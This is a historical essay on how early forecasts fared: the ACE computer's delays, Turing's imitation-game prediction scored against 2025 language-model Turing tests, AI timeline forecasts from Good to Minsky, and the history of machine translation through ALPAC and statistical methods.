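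Darwin's three years would have ended in April 1949, only a month before the Cambridge computer first ran. His estimate was about right for a computer with delay lines, provided the designer accepted an ordinary design and had his own engineers. Turing was right that his approach produced a faster machine with fewer valves, but Cambridge had a computer a year before Teddington did.

### The American machines

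Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania began ENIAC in 1943 to calculate the paths of artillery shells for the US Army. They had it working around the end of 1945, too late for the war. It had over seven times as many valves as the largest Colossus, but it was not a stored-program computer.

EDVAC, which was meant to remove that limitation, came from the same group and took much longer. Von Neumann described the design in the first half of 1945, and the machine was not fully working until 1952. Memory was one reason for the difference, but the project also lost its leaders. Von Neumann and two colleagues left for the Princeton project, and ENIAC's two chief designers, Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, started a company. The Princeton machine took from 1946 to the summer of 1951, partly because of the Selectron.

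Whirlwind, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began in 1944 as an aircraft simulator and became a general-purpose computer. Copeland and Proudfoot count it among the machines that first operated in 1949. Comparing promised and actual dates is difficult when a project's purpose changes this much, because the two dates refer to different machines.

The table gives the date each computer first ran a working program, where the records allow. The delay ratios are measured from the date of the forecast.

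| Machine | Start | Promised date and cost | Actual date and cost | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC | 1943 | | About the end of 1945; £80,000–100,000, according to Womersley | |
| Whirlwind | 1944 | | 1949 | |
| EDVAC | 1945 | | 1952 | |
| Full ACE | End of 1945 | April 1949; £50,000–100,000 | Late 1958 | 4.2 |
| Princeton machine | 1946 | | Summer 1951 | |
| EDSAC | 1946 | | May 1949 | |
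| Manchester Baby | 1947 | | 21 June 1948 | |
| Test Assembly | 1947 | End of November 1947 | Darwin stopped it in 1947 | |
| MOSAIC | 1947 | | Late 1952 or early 1953 | |
| Pilot ACE | Spring 1948 | End of 1949; about £10,000, as estimated in 1946 | 10 May 1950 | About 1.4 |

Where an entry is blank, the builders may still have promised something. The US Army, for example, presumably paid for ENIAC against some budget and schedule. The blanks leave only two ratios, both from the same laboratory, which is far too few to show how late early computers usually were. Both ratios fail the 30% rule, though the Pilot ACE's fails only narrowly.

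The two earliest detailed designs for stored-program computers, EDVAC's and the ACE's, were among the last to be finished. Copeland and Proudfoot conclude that the Baby's logical design was virtually identical to one from Princeton in 1946, yet the Baby ran three years before the Princeton machine. Having the best plan early was a poor guide to who would finish first. Being willing to cut the plan down to what the available memory could support helped more.

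### Ambition or management?

Historians have offered two main explanations for the ACE's delay. One is that Turing asked for too much. His colleagues at the laboratory thought so at the time, and the memory he wanted was enormous by 1946 standards. The other is that the laboratory managed the project badly. Copeland and Proudfoot hold this view, and think the Test Assembly might easily have run a trial program before mid-1948, ahead of the Baby.

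Copeland and Proudfoot's best evidence about the large machine is MOSAIC, which Coombs and Chandler built for the Ministry of Supply after the laboratory gave up on the Post Office. It was based on Version VII of Turing's design, had between 6,000 and 7,000 valves, and filled four rooms. Coombs insisted that the two of them had designed "every scrap" of it. It ran its first program in late 1952 or early 1953 and later calculated aircraft paths from radar data. Copeland and Proudfoot argue that if two engineers could do this, a properly staffed team could have had something close to Version VII working in the very early 1950s.

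This is a good argument against the claim that nobody could have built a large ACE, but it gives much less support to Darwin's date. MOSAIC ran at about half the speed Turing intended, and its memory held some 41,000 digits, a fifth of the 1945 figure. Its builders also benefited from others' experience, since they borrowed the layout of their delay lines from EDSAC. MOSAIC did not enter service until 1955. Even if we accept the argument in full and suppose that a large ACE could have run in early 1951, it would have taken nearly five years instead of three, a delay ratio of 1.6.

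The full ACE supports the same conclusion. The laboratory finally started work on it in 1954 with a settled team, a successful pilot and a policy of using proven components, but still took about four years. In 1946, Darwin had allowed three years for a machine with five times as much fast memory, when nobody had yet built even a small one.

For roughly the first two of the twelve and a half years, until spring 1948, the laboratory built almost nothing, mostly because of management, though Turing's constant redesigning contributed. The Pilot ACE took about another two. For more than four years after that, the laboratory improved and used the pilot and helped English Electric produce a commercial version. That was sensible, since the pilot was doing useful work, but it adds more to the delay ratio than anything else. The laboratory spent roughly the last four years on the full machine. So a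 ratio of 4.2 greatly exaggerates how wrong Darwin was about the engineering. A figure between 1.5 and 2 seems fairer.

Copeland and Proudfoot also blame the secrecy around Colossus, suggesting that Darwin might have found Coombs and Chandler more resources if he had known what the pair did in the war. This is possible, but Radley and Flowers knew all about Colossus and still spared only two men, because the telephone system needed the others. Hartree, the ACE's strongest supporter on the Executive Committee, had also seen Colossus, and knowing about it could not have reassured Darwin about the ACE's memory.

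Peacetime probably mattered more than secrecy. The department that had devoted its whole laboratory to Colossus now had customers waiting for telephones, and work on the ACE had to compete with their orders.

### One machine for the whole country

Darwin was too hopeful about when the ACE would arrive, but he badly underestimated how many computers people would want. In the same letter of April 1946, he wrote that it was "very possible" that "one machine would suffice" for all the problems the whole country might send it. Womersley had told the committee much the same thing. He thought a second machine would cost only about a quarter as much as the first, but that the ACE would have so much capacity that nobody would need another.

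In 1946 a "computer" usually meant a person paid to do calculations, and in 1947 Turing estimated that the ACE would do the work of about 10,000 of them. Anyone who compared the machine's speed with the amount of calculation people were already paying for would conclude that one machine was enough.

This treats demand as fixed, although the machine's main purpose was to make calculation much cheaper. The committee had already heard reasons to doubt that assumption. Hartree told the March meeting that the ACE would open up "completely new ranges of problems". Before the laboratory had built its first machine, an official from the Ministry of Supply was wondering whether armaments researchers should have a similar one of their own.

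English Electric delivered the first DEUCE, its commercial version of the Pilot ACE, in March 1955, and sold more than thirty. Customers used them to design aircraft and nuclear reactors, calculate income tax tables, choose sites for power stations and prospect for oil. Some of this demand would have been almost impossible to foresee. After the Comet airliner disaster of 1954, for instance, the law required aircraft manufacturers to calculate whether their planes' wings would flutter, and several bought a DEUCE to do it. In the United States, Huskey used Turing's principles to design the Bendix G-15, a single-user computer about the size of a large refrigerator. Bendix sold over 400 of them.

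Darwin's forecast was wrong by any reasonable standard, although these figures are an imperfect test of it. He gave no date, was writing only about Britain, and had in mind a much larger machine than the DEUCE or the G-15. At least one DEUCE went to Australia, and the G-15 was an American product.

Darwin had also written that a small machine would be "too limited to be worth constructing for its own sake". The Pilot ACE earned about £100,000, as much as the highest cost estimate for the entire project, before the laboratory retired it in 1955.

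## Thinking machines: dated predictions from Turing to Minsky and what became of them

While working on the ACE, according to Copeland and Proudfoot, Turing said that practical computing interested him less than the chance to build "models of the action of the brain". Over the next quarter of a century, he and other researchers forecast machines that would play chess, hold a conversation or match human intelligence in general. Almost every dated forecast was late or has still not come true, but some were much later than others. Some forecasters had a working program as evidence, while others had only an analogy with the brain or an estimate of the storage and programming required.

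### Turing's forecasts, 1945–1952

In his 1945 report on the ACE, Turing suggested that computers would be able to play "very good chess". He predicted only that this was possible and gave no date, and he proved correct. In 1983 a program called Belle became the first to earn the rank of master in American tournaments.

In February 1947 Turing told the London Mathematical Society that the brain probably stored about ten thousand million binary digits, most of them for visual impressions. He thought researchers might make real progress with a few million digits if they kept to a limited field such as chess. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, he compared a baby's brain to a machine with little organisation, which training could gradually organise, but he still gave no date for an intelligent machine. That year he and the economist David Champernowne also devised a chess program, Turochamp,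 whose moves they had to work out by hand.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A man and a woman exchange typed messages with a judge in another room, who must work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the judge and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the judge would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the usual modern version, the judge has to tell a machine from a person.

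Turing believed that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits to play the imitation game so well that, after five minutes of questioning, "an average interrogator will not have more than 70 per cent chance" of identifying the players correctly.

Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for this prediction, but he did estimate the storage and labour required. Estimates of the brain's capacity ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits, and he favoured the low end. He assumed that only a small fraction of this capacity was used for the higher kinds of thinking, so 10⁹ digits should be enough for the imitation game. That was about 6,000 times the capacity of the Manchester computer, but he expected engineers to provide it.

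Turing based his labour estimate on his own output of about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, a program of 10⁹ digits would take one person a million days, and about sixty people could finish it in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". This calculation was not the source of his date, because he had assumed the fifty years to work out the number of programmers. He gave no separate reason for choosing fifty. He also hoped it would be quicker to program something like a child's mind and then teach it.

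Turing was much more cautious about a harder test. In a BBC radio discussion in January 1952, Max Newman suggested that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. Turing agreed and said it would take "at least 100 years". This is consistent with his earlier forecast, since five minutes with an average judge is far easier than an unrestricted examination. The 1952 remark gives only an earliest date, 2052, so it can be proved wrong only if a machine passes such a test before then.

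### The 1950 forecast and the test of 2025

The best evidence for scoring Turing's forecast comes from an experiment with large language models, AI systems that learn to produce text from vast amounts of writing. Jones and Bergen first reported the experiment in 2025 and describe it in full in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). They recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

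Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen. After five minutes at most, the judge had to decide which was the person. Participants played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. All the language models received instructions to convince the judge that they were human. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture well.

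The researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s, to check that judges could recognise an obvious machine. The table shows how often judges correctly identified the person, across 1,023 games. Turing predicted a figure of 70% or less.

| Machine | Student judges | Prolific judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 31% | 24% |
| LLaMa with persona | 55% | 35% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 72% | 58% |
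| LLaMa without persona | 74% | 53% |
| ELIZA | 82% | 73% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 83% | 75% |

With the persona, both models easily met Turing's 70% figure in both groups. Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of games, so they did worse than chance. Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing only if judges did no better than chance, which is stricter than Turing's 70%. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that Turing offered the 70% as a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not as the standard for winning the game.

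The forecast took 75 years to come true, from 1950 to 2025, instead of 50, a delay ratio of 1.5. It fails the 30% rule, which would have allowed any date from 1985 to 2015. The result hardly changes with an easier format, in which judges talk to one partner at a time. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), the best version of GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), the rate was 54%. Using 2023 as the arrival date gives a ratio of 1.46.

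Turing's storage estimate was much less accurate. LLaMa-3.1-405B contains 405 billion adjustable numbers, which take up about 6.5 × 10¹² binary digits at the usual sixteen digits each. That is about 6,500 times his estimate of 10⁹. A smaller model might do, but no result here shows that 10⁹ digits are enough. Yet the hardware he asked for arrived almost exactly on time, since an ordinary home computer in 2000 had roughly 10⁹ digits of working memory. The program, which Turing had called the main problem, was still missing. The eventual solution was closer to his proposal of teaching a machine than to having sixty people write code for fifty years.

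Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, object that the experiment's participants switched between judging and being judged, took no quiz on the instructions and earned no bonus for correct answers. They also find it suspicious that so many judges failed to recognize ELIZA as a machine. In their own version, each participant had one role, and the judge and the human witness both earned an extra fifty cents if the judge was right. They report that an off-the-shelf language model could pass a two-minute test with a single chat window but failed this stricter one.

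The time limit alone doesn't seem to explain Jones and Bergen's result. When they repeated the test with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute conversations, judges chose the newer GPT-5 over the person in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17% (Dolan 2026, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*). The longer test doesn't answer the objection about the judges' motivation. But Turing specified an average interrogator, and a student or paid volunteer with no special reason to try hard arguably fits that description. The objection is therefore a better reason to doubt that the machines matched human intelligence than to change the score.

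The conversations provide stronger reasons for that doubt. Judges made small talk in 61% of games but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often justified their verdicts by the style of the writing. Without a persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the successful models won by making human-like mistakes, and that he doubted these were the traits Turing had in mind.

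ELIZA's result is also a reason for caution about the 70% figure. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, came within three percentage points of that figure over 73 games with the Prolific judges, so it could have met it by luck. If Turing had written 75%, ELIZA would have passed with these judges, although it understood nothing they wrote. The delay ratio of 1.5 is a fair score for Turing's sentence, but it doesn't measure the delay in building a thinking machine.

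Turing's second forecast was that by the end of the century educated people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Unlike the first, this was an adoption forecast, because it concerned how people would use a word. In 2000, anyone who said that a computer was thinking could still have expected to be contradicted.

### Two other codebreakers, Good and Michie

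I. J. (Jack) Good had worked with Turing on German naval codes before moving to Newman's section. He forecast several times that a machine would be clever enough to design better machines, which would then design better ones still. Muehlhauser (2016), whose study for Open Philanthropy traced many early AI forecasts to the original documents, found four such forecasts by Good in eleven years.

| Year | What Good forecast | Date he gave | Delay ratio by 2026 |
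|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | "A really useful artificial brain" | 1979, or between about 1972 and 1989 | Depends on "useful" |
| 1962 | A machine that brings about an explosion in science | 1978 | At least 4.0 |
| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine" | Before 2001, "more probable than not" | At least 1.7 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1994, give or take ten years | At least 2.3 |

In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Nobody had built one by 2000, and even by 2026 no machine clearly met this demanding definition. But Good had said only that one would more likely than not be built by 2000, and a single failure can't refute a claim of that kind. His 1962 forecast, which gave a single date sixteen years ahead, looks much worse.

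In 1962, Good argued from evolution, which had taken billions of years to produce the human baby, with only about a million of those years in human form. He inferred that the hard part was to match the intelligence of a small lizard. A machine as capable as a baby would then cost many times more, but one as capable as the infant Newton would cost only slightly more than that. He estimated the total at around $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. Nobody had built a machine comparable to a lizard's brain, and his argument gave no basis for predicting when anyone would.

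In 1962 Good expected the machine in 1978, but in 1970 he revised the date to 1994. He also gave ranges, which few others did, though they were too narrow.

Donald Michie, who had worked on Tunny at Bletchley Park and later led AI research at Edinburgh, surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field in 1972. He asked them to estimate when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human, and published the results in 1973.

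| Answer | Share | Equivalent date |
|---|---|---|
| Within 20 years | 27% | By 1992 |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | 1992–2022 |
| More than 50 years | 42% | After 2022 |

The first group was wrong, and the second probably was too, since AI systems in 2022 still failed at many tasks that adults find easy. The third group may yet be right. If we spread the middle group's answers evenly over its thirty years, the median answer was about 42 years, or 2014. With a margin of 30%, that forecast would not fail until the second half of 2026. An even spread is a crude assumption for such a wide bracket, and Michie does not seem to have asked how confident people were. Even so, the typical researcher of 1972 was far less wrong than the famous forecasts of the period suggest.

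### Simon, Newell and Minsky

The best-known forecasts came from American researchers who had not worked on the wartime codebreaking machines. In a 1957 talk, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon made four predictions for the next ten years. He and his colleague Allen Newell published the talk in 1958.

| Prediction | Outcome | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997 | 4.0 |
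| A computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s that people had posed | 3.9, if proof without discovery counts |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Critics disagreed about the compositions of David Cope's program in the 1990s | No agreed date |
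| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | Many psychologists use computer models, but most theories do not take this form | At least 6.9 |

All four missed the deadline by a wide margin. The fourth was again an adoption forecast, which depended on what psychologists chose to do.

Simon and Newell had better evidence than Turing in one respect, because they had a working program. Their Logic Theorist, written with the programmer Cliff Shaw, had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. Other programs had already played weak chess and composed a string quartet. In their first three predictions, Simon and Newell assumed that computers would soon do at the highest level what they could already do modestly.

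Chess shows why this was wrong. With about thirty legal moves in a typical position, looking one move further ahead for each side multiplies the possibilities by about 900. Extending a program's search from two moves ahead to six therefore takes vastly more computation. A 1982 *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes called this mistake the "first-step fallacy", the belief that success with a simple system is the first step towards a practical, intelligent one.

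Many early researchers also believed that understanding great chess would mean understanding the core of human thought. Deep Blue could only play chess, and it won partly by examining around 200 million positions a second. Even if Simon had been right about the date, the victory would not have provided the insight into human thought that he and his colleagues expected.

Simon's most quoted forecast is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Many writers date it to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser traced it to 1960. The earlier date moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980 and raises the delay ratio as of 2026 from at least 3.0 to at least 3.3.

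Muehlhauser also argues that the sentence is less extreme in context. Simon went on to write that people would keep their "greatest comparative advantage" in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, personal services and some kinds of problem-solving. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better, provided the machines' lead is larger in other jobs. The passage therefore limits Simon's forecast about employment, which he based on what he called "some armchair analysis", but not his sweeping claim about what machines could do.

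Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was more careful at first. In 1961 he wrote that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his generation's lifetime. In 1967 he went further, writing that within a generation few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". As evidence he listed programs that played games, learned to play them, did abstract mathematics or handled some ordinary English. If a generation is thirty years, his deadline was 1997. Even if the AI systems of the mid-2020s meet his description, his delay ratio is about 2.

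Minsky may not have made the most extreme forecast of the period. In November 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years". The reporter, Brad Darrach, added that other researchers thought fifteen years more likely. Minsky denied having said it, wrote a long rebuttal, and in the 1990s called the quotation "made up".

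There are good reasons to believe him. Darrach misspelled the name of Shakey, the robot his article was about, and called Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that the robot could travel about the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. A researcher who had spent much time with Darrach said that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context. But Minsky's claim that he had always expected it to take between four and four hundred years is hard to confirm. The earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky giving such a range is from 1981. The 1967 forecast should count against Minsky, but not the 1970 one.

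### How typical the famous forecasts were

Muehlhauser read several histories of AI and looked up the forecasts they cited. He concluded that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers often exaggerate it. Most early publications gave no timetable. The confident dates came from a few prominent researchers, although he notes that those who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it.

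John Pierce, head of research at Bell Labs, expected slow progress. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" John McCarthy, another AI pioneer, also failed to persuade him. By one estimate, a 2015 smartphone was 2.9 million times as fast as the 704.

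Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, argued in more detail on the same panel that a computer could imitate the brain only if someone could describe the brain exactly, and that nobody could. He suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages would need a different kind of machine, in which no single component had a simple job and groups of components worked together. This is a fair description of the neural networks behind today's language models. Shannon thought the parts would probably be available within a decade, but that the design might be very difficult to invent. In 1963 he wrote that machines cleverer than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

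The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the longest case against the optimists in a 1965 report for RAND. Historians disagree about its quality, but Muehlhauser found it largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, which relied on rules that programmers wrote by hand. He thinks someone who spent more than forty hours studying the field at the time would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He might have believed the optimists himself if he had spent fewer than fifteen hours and talked mostly to them. He admits that hindsight makes this easier to say.

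Michie's survey partly supports his view, but it also suggests that optimism extended beyond a few famous men. In 1972, after years of disappointing results, more than a quarter of the researchers who answered still expected human-level machines within twenty years.

Others have tried to judge AI forecasters by collecting as many dated predictions as possible. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions from the 1950s onwards. They reduced the 95 that gave some indication of when AI would arrive to a single date each. Where a forecaster gave a range, Armstrong took either a date the forecaster had named or the midpoint (*AI timeline prediction data*). Single dates make forecasts easy to compare, but hide the caution of someone like Good, who gave ranges on purpose.

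Armstrong and Sotala found that experts disagreed widely, and that the most common forecast put AI 15 to 25 years away. Good in 1959 and Simon in 1960 had both said twenty years. If forecasters keep giving the same number of years as the decades pass, they probably know little about how far the work has progressed.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported, mistakenly, that experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts, and this became one of the paper's best-known results. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistake to an error in building and reading a spreadsheet, and both men agreed with her. Her correction means that this analysis gives no reason to think experts are no better than non-experts, but it doesn't show that they are better.

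The collection is also weak evidence about the early optimists. Muehlhauser sorted a later set of 65 individual forecasts and found that only five were made by the first AI scientists before 1971. Another 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and 23 came from a single series of interviews in 2011 and 2012.

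## Machine translation: from the codebreaking analogy of 1947 to working systems

Forecasts of machine translation were easier to check than forecasts of thinking machines, since anyone who reads both languages can judge a translation. The idea came from wartime codebreaking. In March 1947 Warren Weaver, a mathematician who directed science funding at the Rockefeller Foundation, asked Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whether a computer could translate. Weaver knew nothing official about the new codebreaking methods, but he had inferred that they worked even on messages in an unknown language. When he looked at a Russian article, he imagined that it was "really written in English" and only needed decoding.

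### Weaver's analogy and Wiener's reply

Weaver and Wiener (1947) exchanged three letters on machine translation. Weaver said he would accept inelegant but intelligible translations of scientific papers. Wiener replied that the boundaries between words in different languages were too vague, and that mechanising language was "very premature". He added that even Basic English, a simplified form of English, relied heavily on words like "get". Weaver answered that a machine could store "get up" and "get over" as separate entries. A vocabulary of 2,000 words gives four million possible pairs (2,000 × 2,000), which he thought a modern computer could manage.

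The IBM 701, used in 1954 for the first public demonstration of machine translation, had drum storage for 8,192 groups of five letters. One entry in its Russian dictionary took up ten groups, so the drums could hold only about 800 entries of that size.

Weaver (1949), in *Translation*, a memorandum to other researchers, supported the analogy with a story from the war. A mathematician had enciphered a Turkish message of about a hundred words. A colleague recovered it by the next day without knowing Turkish or even that the message was in Turkish. Weaver guessed that the method relied on patterns of letters that are partly the same in all languages. He never found out whether this was true, but Scientific American's *Translating Machines?* (December 1949) described his guess as a discovery by wartime cryptographers.

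The story is weaker evidence than Weaver thought. The colleague had turned numbers back into Turkish, but he reported that he had failed because he couldn't read the result, which someone still had to translate.

Deciphering a message recovers the one text that was enciphered. No such procedure exists for translation, because a word in one language often corresponds to several in another. Weaver knew this and gave the example of "fast", which can mean "rapid" or "motionless". He suggested that the machine use a few words on either side to determine the meaning, and that researchers find out how many words were needed.

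Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom MIT had appointed in 1951 to study machine translation, published an objection in 1960. His example came from a story about a boy looking for his toy box: "The box was in the pen." The pen must be a playpen, but a reader can't work that out from grammar alone and has to know that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens. Bar-Hillel thought that a machine would need an encyclopaedia of such facts, and that giving it one was hopeless.

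Weaver made a better argument than the Turkish story when he wrote that a translation process with a stated rate of error was almost surely attainable, although "perfect" translation almost surely was not. He gave no date for this forecast, and it came true. But he had more hope for finding a universal language underlying all the others and translating through that.

Andrew Booth, a computer builder at Birkbeck College in London, had made a bolder claim in February 1948, writing that a machine of the type he envisaged could translate "without any modification in its design". When Weaver visited him that May, Booth and a colleague had worked out only how to look words up in a dictionary. But according to Hutchins (1997), Weaver's memorandum effectively launched research in the United States.

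### The Georgetown–IBM demonstration of 1954

Leon Dostert, who ran the language institute at Georgetown University in Washington, had successfully introduced simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg war crimes trials, although many people had thought it unworkable. Hutchins recounts in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that Dostert went to a conference on machine translation in 1952 as a sceptic. He left convinced that a small practical experiment would be more useful than further theory, and persuaded IBM to collaborate.

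On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian entered Russian sentences on punched cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English. IBM reported more than sixty sentences. The program used six rules and a dictionary of 250 entries, each a word, a stem or an ending.

Each entry had at most two English equivalents and code numbers that helped the program choose between them. The stem *ugl-*, for example, could mean "coal" or "angle". Its code made the program check the next entry, which in *ugla* was the ending *-a*. The code for *-a* selected the second equivalent, so the machine printed "angle". Other rules checked the previous entry, reversed two words or left one out.

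Dostert and the linguist Paul Garvin fitted the sentences and the dictionary to each other. Most sentences were short statements about chemistry, such as "TNT is prepared out of coal", that repeated a handful of patterns. About a dozen covered general subjects. There were no questions, negatives or subordinate clauses. Russian has no word for "the", so the codes supplied it where these particular sentences needed it.

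One verb shows how narrow the fit was. *Yavlyayetsya* can mean "appears" or "constitutes", among other things, and the program chose a translation using a code attached to the preceding word. The code for "Vladimir" selected "appears", which was right for "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning". But a Russian sentence saying that Vladimir is the director can use the same verb, and the program would have translated it as "appears" there too.

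Hutchins does not consider the demonstration a fraud. The program ran, and with a larger dictionary it could have translated more chemistry sentences of the same patterns. It could not have been a basis for translating Russian in general, and Dostert's own group abandoned its coding scheme after studying it for a few months. A perfect score on sentences that the programmers chose to suit the program gives almost no information about how it will do on others. Simon and Newell's Logic Theorist faced a harder test, because its theorems came from an existing book.

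Dostert told reporters that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other. But he forecast that in "five, perhaps three, years" the electronic conversion of meaning, in important areas of several languages, "may well be an accomplished fact". He also said that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, which was 80 times the experiment's vocabulary with only about 17 times its rules. Nothing in the experiment supported this estimate. Some newspapers went further. The *Christian Science Monitor* reported that IBM and Georgetown expected machines to be translating all languages within a few years.

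The demonstration worked as a way of raising money. The Central Intelligence Agency, whose director was a friend of Dostert's, gave Georgetown about $400,000 over three years and later nearly $1.5 million more, channelling the money through the National Science Foundation. Other groups in the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union soon started their own work.

### The ALPAC review of 1966

By 1964 the American agencies funding machine translation research wanted advice on whether to continue, and they turned to the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Labs, who had been sceptical of Minsky's bets three years earlier.

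ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) defined machine translation as going from source text to useful target text without human translation or editing. By that definition, nobody had achieved it for general scientific writing. In 1962, after eight years of work, Georgetown still needed people to correct its output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. The US Air Force had a system for translating Russian in full operation from February 1964, but it also relied on human editors.

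The committee printed samples of unedited output from four systems, all translating the same article on space biology. The Air Force system turned "cells of different tissues" into "cages of different fabrics", because the Russian words for "cell" and "tissue" can also mean "cage" and "fabric". Another system rendered guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets".

In an experiment for ALPAC, the psychologist John Carroll asked 18 Harvard students who knew no Russian to rate the intelligibility of sentences from six translations on a scale from 1 to 9. The three human translations averaged 8.3, 8.2 and 7.4, and the three machine translations 5.7, 5.5 and 4.7. A score of 5 meant that the general idea became clear only after considerable study.

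The committee also cited a reading test on Russian scientific documents. In physics, comprehension was 29% lower among people who read raw machine output than among those who read human translations, and they read 21% more slowly. Editing the output reduced the loss of comprehension to 13% in physics, but only from 25% to 23% in the earth sciences.

Cost hurt the case for machine translation just as much. ALPAC estimated what a hypothetical agency would pay to have eleven million words of Russian translated, though it admitted lacking some of the data.

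| Method | Quality | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff translators | Good | $440,000 |
| Contract translators | Fair to good | $350,000 |
| Joint Publications Research Service, a government office using part-time specialists | Fair | $240,000 |
| Machine output, unedited | Unsatisfactory | Over $80,000 |
| Machine output, edited by people | Fair | $400,000 |
| Human translators with computer-made glossaries | Excellent | $310,000 |

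Raw machine output was cheap but poor, and correcting it used up most of the savings. The Air Force system was also slow, taking 109 days on average to deliver a document, while the Joint Publications Research Service guaranteed fifty pages in fifteen days.

ALPAC compared these results with some of the 1954 sentences, which were more readable than anything the systems of the 1960s produced. Hutchins criticises the committee for using a showcase demonstration as a standard. He is right that the comparison couldn't show that the technology had got worse, but the committee did say that the earlier text was "simple, or selected" and called such results deceptively encouraging.

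The committee's argument about demand was weaker. It found no shortage of translators, since the Joint Publications Research Service used only about 300 of its 4,000 contractors in an average month. It put all American spending on translation at about $22 million a year, and was puzzled that anyone would spend heavily on mechanising such a small trade. This reasoning was sensible for an agency planning its next budget, but the committee measured demand at 1960s prices, much as Darwin had done for calculation when he thought that one computer would be enough for Britain. People now use free translation for menus, messages and web pages that they would never have paid someone to translate.

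The government had spent some $20 million on machine translation and related work in ten years. ALPAC saw "no immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation, and recommended funding basic research on language and practical aids for human translators. Pierce suggested $2.5–3 million a year for the basic research. Funding for machine translation fell sharply, and Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had projects. Pangeanic, a translation company, thinks the report's impact has been exaggerated, because some of the work continued, notably at Wayne State University. The Air Force also kept using machine translation, and in 1970 it replaced its system with a newer one, SYSTRAN.

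### The return of statistics

For the next two decades, most systems used rules and dictionaries that people wrote by hand. Around 1990 Peter Brown and his colleagues at IBM tried an approach much closer to Weaver's statistical suggestion. They had a computer estimate how often each English word corresponds to each French word, using the proceedings of the Canadian Parliament, which exist in both languages.

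To translate a French sentence *f*, their program looked for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*). P(*e*) is the probability that someone would write *e*, which the program estimated from English text. P(*f* | *e*) is the probability that *f* would be the French version of *e*, which it estimated from the paired texts. The program treated the French as English that had passed through a noisy channel, an idea from Claude Shannon's work, which Weaver had cited in 1949.

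The same method can in principle deal with Bar-Hillel's pen. A translator into German must choose between *Stift*, for writing, and *Laufstall*, for a child. Suppose that English versions of German texts use "pen" for *Stift* 50% of the time and for *Laufstall* only 10%, because they usually have "playpen". On this evidence *Stift* is the better choice. But suppose also that German texts mention boxes in playpens twenty times as often as boxes in writing pens. *Stift* then scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and *Laufstall* scores 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the program chooses correctly without knowing the size of anything. (These figures are invented.)

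IBM's early programs would probably have failed anyway, because they judged how likely a word was from only the one or two words before it, and "box" was further away than that. Google began moving its translation service to neural networks in 2016. These networks use the whole sentence when choosing each word, and large language models can use a whole document. Much of the progress since 1990 has come from widening Weaver's slit, the span of text considered around each word, which required far more text and computing power than anyone had in 1949.

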